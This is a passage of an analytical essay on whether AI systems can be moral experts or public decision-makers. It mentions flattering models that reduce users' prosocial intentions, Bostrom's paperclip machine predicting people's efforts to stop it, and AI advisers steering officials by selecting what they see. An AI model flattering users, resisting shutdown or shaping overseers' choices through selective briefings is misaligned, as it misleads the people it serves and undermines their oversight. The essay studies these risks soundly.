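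McGrath separates two ways of taking a moral view on trust. If a historian says that one Nazi was worse than the others, a student can reasonably believe it, because the historian knows more about what each man did. McGrath calls this impure deference, since the student is relying on historical knowledge. Pure deference means adopting someone's moral view when both people have the same facts. One of her examples is a man who knows all about factory farming and sees nothing wrong with it, but becomes a vegetarian because his wife says that eating meat is immoral. Most people find this odd, though they would not find it odd if he turned left on her advice because she had a better sense of direction.

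McGrath believes that moral questions have correct answers and that people can, in principle, learn them from others, so she rejects the explanation that there is nothing for anyone to be an expert on. But it is hard to find out whom to trust. Anyone can check a weather app by going outside, or judge a cobbler by wearing the shoes, without knowing meteorology or shoemaking. Singer and the Harvard philosopher Christine Korsgaard, however, hold rival moral theories, and the only way to tell which of them is more reliable is to use one's own moral judgement. People with bad moral judgement most need good advice, but they are therefore also the least able to recognise it and will tend to choose bad experts.

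This applies fully to Sætra's magical box. Its owners could test whether its policies achieved the goals they had set, but they could not test in the same way whether those goals were right.

McGrath thinks people can have some evidence of whose moral judgement is better. If you have often disagreed with a friend and later come round to her view, you have some reason to trust her the next time you disagree. There is similar evidence for moral theories. Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time on the treatment of animals and John Stuart Mill on the rights of women, and McGrath accepts that this counts in favour of utilitarianism, the theory they shared, on which the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing. But this evidence depends on today's moral views being correct, and an AI that departed from those views would look mistaken even if it was ahead of its time.

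Others think she concedes too little. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* argues that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality can now reasonably regard themselves as better placed than their opponents to judge those issues. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the oddity of moral deference differently, suggesting that deference seems strange in any field when the other person is no better placed to know. That explanation leaves more room for deferring to a machine, because people would have less reason to find this odd, provided they had grounds to think the machine was better placed.

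David Archard, a British philosopher, also doubts that moral philosophers are experts to whom others should defer. He argues that moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know and live by. A theorist can develop that morality more fully but has no separate source of moral knowledge. This argument does not depend on experts being hard to identify. In *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, Gordon (2014) rejects the argument. A difficulty for Archard is that common sense once accepted slavery, so someone who reasons carefully from its better parts may have to overrule the rest.

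### Philosophers and the order of the questions

Psychologists can test part of Singer's claim without knowing which moral views are correct. If a person judges the same case differently because of the order or wording of the questions, something irrelevant is affecting the judgement. If training makes people more reliable, it should reduce these effects.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that the order of the cases influenced professional philosophers about as much as other people. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they tried to give expertise a better chance of reducing this effect, and recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

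Each participant rated two versions of the trolley problem, which most philosophers know well. In one version, a person can save five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker into its path. Among participants who saw these two versions, 24% gave them the same moral rating when the switch came first, and 45% did so when the push came first. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated their two cases the same rose from 26% to 56% when the switch case came second.

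The wording of a second puzzle had an even larger effect. A disease will kill 800 people unless officials act. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. On average, each saves 200. Of the philosophers who read how many people would be saved, 32% chose the gamble, compared with 79% of those who read how many would die. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had assigned the wording at random, so the difference suggests that at least 47% of philosophers would have chosen differently had they read the other version. The equivalent figure for non-philosophers was 40%.

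Half the participants were told to reflect, had to wait before answering, and were advised to consider other ways of describing the case. They took almost twice as long as the others, or longer, but the effects were no smaller. Nor were they smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these very puzzles.

These findings have limits. Some participants may have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option more attractive. The 2012 study also found that the order of the cases changed which general principles philosophers endorsed, but the later study did not replicate this for the main principle. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing and found that moral philosophers may have an advantage in one of them, although that result would not remain significant under a stricter statistical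 correction. Moral thinking also involves more than quick reactions to puzzles, and a philosopher who spends years on a book may do better. Still, the experiments make it hard to assume that training and general cleverness bring reliable moral judgement.

### Rating a machine's advice

In a 2025 study, the psychologist Danica Dillion and her colleagues compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to Scientific American, which described an earlier version of the study, 900 people recruited online rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The researchers suggested that language models had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning.

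Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, asked whether better-informed raters would agree. They used 20 dilemmas from the same column, all published after the release of the GPT-4 model they tested, and gave the model one of Appiah's replies as an example so that its style would match his. Participants who did not know which advice was the model's chose it as more useful 57% of the time. Members of the public preferred it 59.6% of the time. An expert panel of only 17 academics and clergy preferred it 55.5% of the time, a preference that was not statistically significant.

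A second experiment, with 642 people, examined trust. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% said they would rather hear from a human expert than an AI. Among those who read both replies with labels showing who wrote each, 53.2% preferred the human's, compared with 46.3% among those who read them without labels. GPT-4 is now an old model, and readers might well prefer a current model's replies by a wider margin.

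These are good measures of how people react to advice, but they do not measure whether the advice is correct, because the raters had no answer key. A patient who rates a doctor's manner highly may later learn that the diagnosis was wrong, but no later test shows whether an answer to a moral dilemma was right. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that a rater who reads quickly may reject an answer that Appiah thought about for a long time, and that averaging many such reactions doesn't make them more reliable. Expert raters help only if they are experts in the required sense, which McGrath doubts.

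Style can also affect ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those of university students. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025) attributes that preference to the way the answers were written.

People can rate advice more highly when it is worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed personal conflicts with either a flattering model or one that did not flatter them. Those who used the flattering model rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, possibly because the flattering model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.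 A developer who trained a model on such ratings would teach it to flatter.

Models also fail some of the tests that philosophers fail. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike people, they also tended to favour either "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' answers. Newer models may be more consistent, and researchers can measure this kind of moral improvement.

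Training a model on an ethicist's judgements instead of popular ratings does not avoid the problem. To train an early system called MedEthEx, a medical ethicist considered cases such as a patient refusing treatment, scored how strongly each of four duties applied, and marked the right response. The program then found a rule that fitted all the ethicist's answers. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that MedEthEx could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it predicted what one of them would say. A more intelligent version would predict that ethicist's answers more accurately, including the wrong ones.

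### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

An AI might be excellent at working out what is right and have no interest in doing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this possibility in 2012 as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By "intelligence", Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake.

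A machine can get better at pursuing a goal without the goal itself getting better. A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reverses the scoring, the program can use the same search to try to lose, and a faster processor will make it better at losing. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It might understand human morality perfectly and use that understanding only to predict what people will do to stop it.

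Unlike chess programs, language models acquire their abilities and their values from much of the same training. But a model can still be skilled at moral argument without being committed to a moral view. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers in the GPT-4 study, notes that a single model can give ethical advice in the style of Appiah, Mother Teresa or Barack Obama.

Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, reply that people have used reason to correct moral mistakes, and that a better reasoner should be able to correct more of them. Singer, who has this kind of view, told the Mindscape podcast that something in morality is objective and real, although many of our moral intuitions evolved because they helped our ancestors. An AI might be better at identifying which intuitions are only products of evolution and setting them aside.

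The claim that greater intelligence brings better moral judgement supports rule by AI only if moral truths exist, intelligence helps an agent find them, and finding them changes what the agent does. The last condition is doubtful even if the first two hold. Pierson and Gibert mention research in which professional ethicists were more likely than other people to believe in giving to charity but did not give more. Some moral realists answer that anyone who fully grasps a moral truth will want to act on it. Bostrom responds that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever ability is needed to grasp moral truths in that way. He can therefore accept that moral facts exist and still deny that skill at planning will make a machine good.

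The thesis concerns which minds are possible, and does not show that a dangerous one is likely. Developers train models on human writing and reward them for decent behaviour, so a real model's values are far from random. But if a future AI has good values, that will be largely because of its training, so developers cannot skip this work and rely on intelligence to produce good values.

The realist's hope can be tested, at least roughly. If several teams trained models on very different texts, with different starting values, and the models' moral views grew more alike as the models became more capable, that would be some evidence that they were discovering moral truths. The convergence that Mazeika and colleagues found is only weak evidence, because shared training text may explain it, and few realists would want to call the models' exchange rates between lives a discovery.

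### Why a proof is different

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Translating the proof into Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics, took one more day, and OpenAI published both versions later that month.

In Lean, the author writes out the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. Lean checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step does not. Anyone can run the check again, so mathematicians don't need to trust OpenAI, or know anything about the model's motives, to accept the result. They do need to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture they had in mind, but this is much easier than finding a proof.

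Philosophers could put moral arguments into Lean as well. For example:

1. It is wrong to cause great suffering for the sake of a minor pleasure.
2. Factory farming causes great suffering for the sake of a minor pleasure.
3. Therefore factory farming is wrong.

The proof checker Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that either premise is true, which is what people dispute. Some deny that animal suffering matters as much as the first premise implies, and others deny that the pleasure is minor. Similarly, a proof checker can verify Chouldechova's proof that definitions of fairness can conflict, but it can't determine which definition a city should give up.

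Mathematics also rests on premises that nobody can prove, and mathematicians disagree about a few possible axioms. But they almost always agree on whether a proof follows from the axioms it uses, and most work from the same ones. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant, by contrast, disagree about which premises to start from. McGrath thinks morality differs from other subjects in degree, and that moral experts would be easier to identify if a breakthrough brought all moral theorists into agreement. An AI could conceivably produce the argument that does this. People could then examine the argument instead of having to accept its conclusion because of who or what had reached it.

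For now, success in mathematics is weak evidence of good moral judgement. If a government asks for a verdict on assisted dying from a model that has solved a famous mathematical problem, the proof is a reason to expect the model's argument to be logically valid. It gives the government little reason to think the model has given the right weight to a patient's wishes.

### What intelligence does improve

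Many moral disagreements are partly about facts, and a more capable system can help a great deal with the facts. Two people who both think needless pain is wrong may disagree about boiling lobsters only because they disagree about whether lobsters feel pain. Relying on an AI for the answer is McGrath's impure deference. Few people find this troubling, and biologists can check the evidence.

Greater intelligence also improves foresight. A minister who wants to reduce homelessness may choose a rent freeze without realising that it could lead landlords to sell. A system that predicts this would help the minister act on values they already hold. Forecasts can also be checked against results, at least when the results arrive soon enough and nobody disputes how to measure them.

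A better reasoner is also likely to notice inconsistencies, and noticing them can change people's values as well as their choice of means. Bentham thought that suffering was what mattered morally, saw that animals suffer, and concluded that their suffering must count. The step was simple, but most people had not taken it. An AI that compared thousands of a government's decisions might find many similar inconsistencies, such as a compensation scheme that pays less for the same injury in one region than in another.

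Still, somebody has to decide which differences are inconsistencies. Researchers describe a preference for inaction as a bias, yet many philosophers hold that killing someone is worse than letting someone die. Anyone who trained that preference out of a model would be taking a side. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues more generally that choosing which biases a model should keep is itself an ethical decision.

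There is also more than one way to remove an inconsistency. Suppose two people both believe that doctors should always save as many lives as they can, and also that a surgeon must not kill one healthy patient to give his organs to five others. An AI can show them that these beliefs conflict. One may then give up the general principle while the other accepts the killing, and both will be consistent.

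## Can the people governed set and check the values?

When a public system depends on a choice between values, the people who will live under it seem to have a better claim to make that choice than the company that built it. Developers have therefore asked samples of the public to write rules for their models. Legal scholars have proposed limiting AI to advice on contested questions, and governments often promise that a person will check its decisions. Any of these remedies can take a choice away from the operators, but it can also move the choice somewhere less visible, such as the wording of a question or the shortlist of options in a briefing.

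### Rules from a public sample

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Anthropic was already training its Claude models on a list of principles compiled by its own staff. The participants broadly matched the American population in age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

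Polis groups participants who vote alike. It found two groups, and the organisers kept the statements that did well in both. The statement that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities split the two groups, so it did not make the list. About half the ideas in the finished list also appeared in Anthropic's own list. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

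Anthropic then trained one small model on each list. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, people found them about equally helpful and harmless, and their political leanings were similar. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

So a company can train a model on rules from the public without making it less capable. But Anthropic and its partner made many of the choices. They decided to ask only Americans, wrote the first few statements, removed statements they thought irrelevant or unworkable, merged near-duplicates and reworded the rest for training. They were open about all this. Anthropic also decided how to use the result, and later added a principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

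### How the count changes the answer

Even a scrupulous organiser has to decide whom to ask and how to add up the answers. Suppose a city wants rules for an AI that checks benefit claims, and 30% of its residents claim benefits. Participants vote on two rules:

- Rule A: check bank records without warning the claimant.
- Rule B: warn the claimant before checking.

They vote on each rule separately, so anyone who would accept either can support both.

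| | Support for rule A | Support for rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who do not claim benefits | 80% | 50% |
| Claimants | 20% | 80% |
| Sample that matches the population | 62% | 59% |
| Sample with equal numbers from each group | 50% | 65% |
| One group's support multiplied by the other's | 0.16 | 0.40 |

People's opinions are the same in every row, but the winning rule depends on how the city samples people and combines their votes. Rule A wins if the sample matches the population and the city simply counts votes. Rule B wins if the city samples the two groups equally, or if it multiplies their levels of support, which is roughly how Polis looks for statements that every group accepts.

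There is a reasonable case for each method. A matching sample gives every resident the same weight. Sampling the groups equally gives more weight to claimants, whose bank records are at stake. Multiplying protects a minority from a rule it strongly opposes, but it would also let a group block equal treatment. Choosing between these methods is a value judgement, and an organiser who can guess how people will vote can pick the method that gives the result the organiser prefers. The city could reduce that danger by fixing the method before the vote and publishing the results under the other methods as well.

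### Later experiments

OpenAI began its work on public input in 2023 by giving ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In August 2025 it published its own exercise, in which more than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to contested requests and explained their rankings. OpenAI found that the rankings mostly matched its Model Spec. Where they did not, its staff drafted changes, adopted some and held others back. For instance, participants were more willing than the company to let models tailor political messages, but OpenAI kept its restriction because it worried about large-scale political targeting.

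OpenAI gave reasons for its decisions, so outsiders can see where it overruled the participants. The participants, however, had no way to overrule OpenAI.

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked on a different problem, how to combine people's views without reducing them to votes on fixed statements. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher, and described it in *Science* in 2024. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule used the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members then criticised the winning draft, and the system wrote a new one in response.

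Participants preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, so the result does not show that the system beats a professional. Group members' positions also moved closer together, which did not happen when people only exchanged opinions. The researchers repeated the exercise with about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population, and the system again helped groups find common ground.

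This gives people more control than a survey does, because they can object to a statement and see it change. But the software discards most drafts based on predicted votes, before any member has read them. It does not check facts, so a group could agree on a statement that contains a shared mistake. The organisers also choose the question, and a group asked "How should the city's fraud model treat parents?" may never discuss whether the city should have such a model.

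Local governments have since tried AI-assisted consultation on a larger scale. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to suggest and vote on ideas for the county's future. Software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted and summarised the ideas. The consultation reached many more people than a typical survey does, but they were volunteers. In the benefits example, relying on volunteers would favour whichever group had more time to take part.

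Mayer proposes that communities write their own value profiles, in a form that software can read, instead of sharing a single set of values. Each user would choose which profile an AI application should follow. Members who disagreed with their community could copy its profile and change it to make a new one. Mayer has not tested the idea. It would suit a news feed, where one person's choice need not affect anyone else's. It suits public decisions less well, because a benefit claimant cannot choose the values an agency uses to investigate claims.

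Mayer's proposal for public bodies is different and more useful. A police department that used software to direct patrols would have to publish its priorities as numbers, for example 10 for violent crime and 1 for minor infractions. Anyone could then dispute the numbers, and the department could test rival products against them before buying one. All of Mayer's profiles would have to obey fixed rules drawn from human rights, existing law and widely accepted ethical norms. He says the rules need democratic approval but does not explain who would draft them or settle disputes over what they mean. His list of norms includes a commitment to ecological sustainability, which many voters would want to debate.

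### Keeping AI to advice

Another way to limit the operators' influence is to stop AI from making the contested decisions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes this for American government agencies. The agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact".

The article gives AI the largest role in routine casework, such as deciding whether an applicant's medical condition meets the legal definition of disability. The system could match facts to legal categories and write each applicant a personal explanation. In technical rulemaking, such as setting air quality standards, it could summarise the evidence and point out the assumptions behind a conclusion, but experts would still make the judgements. The article limits AI most on trade-offs over which reasonable people disagree, such as how much economic disruption to accept for lower emissions,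 or how to balance privacy against security. There, it argues, AI should show who would gain and lose under each policy and leave the choice to democratic bodies, because an AI that resolved the trade-off would risk values laundering.

To let people check AI's work, each agency would keep a file on every system that contributes to a decision, recording its purpose, test results and successive versions. Courts would defer more to agencies that had audited their systems properly. The aim is close to Weyl's idea of legibility.

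The proposal works only if someone correctly identifies which decisions involve contested values. Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have passed for routine casework, since it sorted individual applications by set criteria. But its designers had to choose a definition of fairness and a cut-off score, and both choices involved trade-offs that the article reserves for democratic bodies. An agency that classifies its own systems could keep such choices from the public by calling them casework.

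Advice can also shape a decision that formally belongs to someone else. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, gives the example of imperial China, where emperors had the right to decide everything but could not read every report. After a major rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to bring some reports forward and delay others. This let them influence policy without forging anything, because an emperor could act only on problems he had heard about.

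Niu expects AI systems that search records, rank documents and draft recommendations to gain the same kind of influence. Approving a polished draft takes minutes, while reconstructing the evidence behind it may take weeks, so a busy official will usually approve. This leaves a lot of room for influence. For example, an adviser who picks 3 out of 20 options to show a minister can choose from 1,140 possible shortlists, and the minister then chooses among only three options.

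Biased help can change people's opinions as well as the choices available to them. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side. Those people were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also shifted towards it.

Niu's statistical evidence is weaker than the historical argument. In data covering several countries from 2016 to 2024, governments with more capacity and more digital administration had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of AI. Niu reads this as evidence that capable administrations can absorb failures before the public hears of them. But these administrations may simply have fewer failures, and a count of public incidents does not show which explanation is right.

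The history is also a warning about human advisers, who have always drafted papers and chosen what ministers see. AI could make their influence easier to check. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* points out that courts and legislators could use AI to question an agency's records at much lower cost. A minister could ask a second system, from a different supplier, what the first briefing left out. Niu proposes that organisations record what evidence the system showed, what it omitted and what happened when somebody objected. With such records and a second system, limiting AI to advice would take real power from its operators. But if one supplier's model searches the files, writes the briefing and answers the minister's questions about it, the supplier could lose its formal power to decide and keep most of its influence.

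### What human reviewers catch

The most common safeguard is a person who can overrule the system. Ben Green, an American researcher, examined 41 policies that required or encouraged human oversight of government algorithms, and argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He also worried that a nominal reviewer lets an agency adopt a flawed system and then blame the reviewer for the system's mistakes.

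Experts can miss errors even in their own field. In a 2023 German study, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct but only about 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

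Reviewers do better when they have information that the system lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child neglect see a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to override the recommendation. Besides the score, staff had what the caller told them and could look up the family's records.

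Working conditions can also affect whether staff overrule a computer. Poland used to sort unemployed people by computer into three categories that determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could change the category but did so in fewer than 1% of cases. They had little time and often worried that they would have to justify a change, so a low rate of overruling doesn't by itself show that a system is accurate.

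The Department for Work and Pensions avoids one of these problems, deference to the fraud score, by not showing caseworkers the score. But even an excellent caseworker cannot tell from a single file that the threshold is too low or that the department has chosen a poor definition of fairness, so case-by-case review does not change how the operator ranks outcomes.

#### Utah's staged review

Utah has a more carefully designed scheme. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

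A physician who approves a prescription in advance can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. Later review can only limit the harm and reveal how often the AI goes wrong, and for that purpose the number of patients matters. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with 1 patient in 100. The chance that the first 100 patients include no such mistake is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

The pilot could easily pass its first stage by luck. With 500 patients, the chance of finding nothing wrong falls below 1% if the physician notices every mistake. If the physician notices only half of them, which the mammogram study suggests is possible, the chance is about 8%.

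Rarer mistakes are much harder to find. If the AI makes a mistake with 1 patient in 1,000, a perfect review of 500 patients would find none about 61% of the time, and a weekly check of 20 patients would take nearly a year, on average, to find one. This may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but these samples would be far too small for a drug that could kill.

The short list probably protects patients more reliably than the later reviews do, because it rules out prescribing anything dangerous. It also takes some discretion away from the company. The reviews move discretion to the physician and to whoever decides how many mistakes are too many. That limit is a value judgement, and the state can set it in public before the results come in. The physician should not depend on the company for work, because the company would then in effect be checking itself.

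### Diella, Albania's AI minister

Independence is the hardest condition to meet when the government operates the system. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI called Diella as a member of the cabinet. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025), Diella was to manage and award all the contracts the government puts out to private companies, and Rama promised that tenders would be "100% free of corruption".

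Rama made a version of the neutrality claim. He said Albania is "a nation of cousins" in which everybody knows somebody, whereas technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals. The avatar delivered a similar message to parliament from a screen and described its loyalty as mathematical. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake or helped a fraud, and suggested it would be the programmer. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* recounts the exchange and also quotes Rama's assurance that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella. That is a much smaller role than Reuters had described.

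Kayser-Bril noted in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that a decree of September 2025 made Rama legally responsible for establishing and running the virtual ministry. Kayser-Bril also warned that a system nobody could audit might make corruption easier, because someone could alter the code or the training data to favour a bidder without leaving a trace.

Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that five months after the appointment it was still technically a chatbot. An IT expert told Shehu there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. The actor whose face and voice the avatar uses has sued, saying she agreed to their use only for the website assistant. The government rejects her claim.

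#### The investigation

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed and oversees Diella. In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court ordered measures including house arrest against senior AKSHI officials. Prosecutors allege that the officials rigged tenders in favour of a criminal group and took kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against AKSHI tenders.

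The investigation covers 19 tenders worth up to about €59 million in total, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). A court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, though an appeal court later overturned part of what prosecutors had requested. By the end of August 2026, police had arrested the two businessmen whom prosecutors regard as central to the scheme.

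No court has convicted anyone in the case, and prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused as of mid-August. The agency's former director was still under investigation in early November. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reports that the High Court replaced her house arrest with a requirement to check in with the police twice a month, and that she may not leave the country. The contract to develop Diella is not among the suspect tenders, so the case is not evidence that anybody manipulated the AI.

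An honest AI could do little about some kinds of corruption. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* says that prosecutors suspect officials of favouring certain companies through unlawful criteria. An AI that applied such criteria impartially would still pick the favoured company.

Suppose a tender gives 60 points for price and 40 for previous work with the agency. The lowest bid gets all 60 points for price, and a higher bid gets proportionally fewer. A newcomer bids €8 million and scores 60 + 0 = 60. A company that already works for the agency bids €10 million and scores 48 + 40 = 88, so it wins and the public pays €2 million more. If the tender had given 90 points for price and 10 for previous work, the newcomer would have won by 90 to 82. The machine calculates the scores correctly in both cases, but the official who set the weights decides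 who gets the contract.

Valuing experience can be reasonable, so unequal weights do not prove corruption. Software could still help investigators by comparing criteria across hundreds of tenders and flagging criteria that only one company could meet, or tenders in which every rival withdrew its complaint. The software would need to belong to someone other than the agency under scrutiny. Verfassungsblog (2026) criticised Albania for introducing Diella quickly, with unclear safeguards and little involvement from the opposition, independent institutions or civil society, the outsiders best placed to do this checking.

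The government has since described a more limited role for AI. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that, under a new centralised purchasing system, AI is to analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella is to keep a virtual file on each business so that bidders don't have to collect the same papers every time. In November 2026 Rama also announced a second procurement AI, Gjoni. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes his promise that the process will be "manually auditable" and that anyone with concerns will be able to follow it. He acknowledged that this was different from the original plan.

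Open records would be a better safeguard than a minister with no relatives to favour. A losing bidder could see how the criteria had decided the contract and challenge those criteria in court. But some of AKSHI's past tenders were state secrets, and if the prosecutors are right, bidders who complained faced threats.

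## Proposals to let AI decide for the world

Diella was to award one small country's contracts, and a losing bidder could still go to court. A few writers have proposed, or at least imagined, AI systems that would decide for everyone on Earth. The Venus Project, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and an essay on a system called the EthiSizer all advocate plans, which differ greatly in ambition and detail. Forethought, a research organisation, analyses how an AI project might come to govern the world but does not argue that one should.

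### Why some people want a world decision-maker

States often fail to act together against dangers they all recognise. In 1992 most governments signed a treaty to prevent dangerous climate change, yet yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Each country keeps the whole benefit of the fuel it burns and suffers only part of the damage.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider what would follow if machines far surpassed people. Such machines might discover a cheap way to destroy humanity, and stopping everyone from using it could require extreme forms of surveillance and agreement. Developers racing to build the machines first might also neglect safety. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest improving existing international institutions. They also mention the more drastic option of favouring paths of AI development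 that give one actor an overwhelming advantage, so that it could stabilise the world if catastrophe threatened.

Current world politics also reflects the values of the powerful. Five countries hold a veto in the United Nations Security Council because they were on the winning side when the Second World War ended in 1945. The International Monetary Fund's most important decisions require 85% of the votes, and the United States, with about 16%, can block them alone. Proponents of AI rule can fairly ask critics to compare it with these arrangements rather than with an ideal democracy.

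But states have sometimes solved global problems without a ruler above them. They ended nearly all production of ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox. These problems were easier than climate change, since substitutes for the chemicals were fairly cheap and nobody profited from smallpox.

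### The Venus Project's managed economy

The American designer Jacque Fresco, who died in 2017, wanted to do away with money and politics. *FAQ Jacque Fresco and The Venus Project*, which a successor group maintains, presents his "resource-based economy" as a feasible plan for a global system. *What is the role of Cybernation as Decision Makers?*, by The Venus Project, describes sensors that would cover the whole economy and send their readings to a central computer system. On farms, for example, the system would monitor groundwater, pests, plant diseases and soil nutrients, and manage the crops accordingly. The organisation doubts that people will still play any significant part in decisions by the late twenty-first century.

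The Venus Project's proposed system would serve the common good, but the plan gives nobody the job of defining what that is. *The Venus Project*, a critical wiki entry, quotes the organisation's answer when asked who makes the decisions: "No one does." The organisation says this is because decisions would follow from a survey of resources, energy and technology, and would give no nation or group an advantage.

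The Venus Project makes one of the purest claims to neutrality, but the claim fails because sensors cannot determine how resources should be used. They might show that a river can supply rice fields or a wetland but not both. Somebody would still have to give the computer a rule for deciding which gets the water, and under this plan the public would not know that anyone had. The Venus Project seems to have overlooked this choice rather than hidden it. Its sensors would address part of Hayek's objection to central planning, since they could collect many facts that Soviet planners never had, but a soil sensor cannot detect what the farmer would rather grow.

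### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) assumed that somebody's choices would shape a powerful AI, and that its programmers had no special right to make them. He proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that.

Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. A helpful friend who knew this would not simply hand over box A, because Fred wants the diamond. Yudkowsky calls this deeper wish Fred's volition. The AI would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act where those wishes agreed and leave matters open where they did not.

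Agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's preferences were, not only on how many people held them, so a weak, confused preference of 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If it found people's wishes too chaotic to predict, it would stop or ask a programmer. Yudkowsky was still revising these rules as he wrote, and he intended the scheme only as a starting point. The AI's first major task would be to find out what procedure people would prefer, and it might then replace itself with something quite different.

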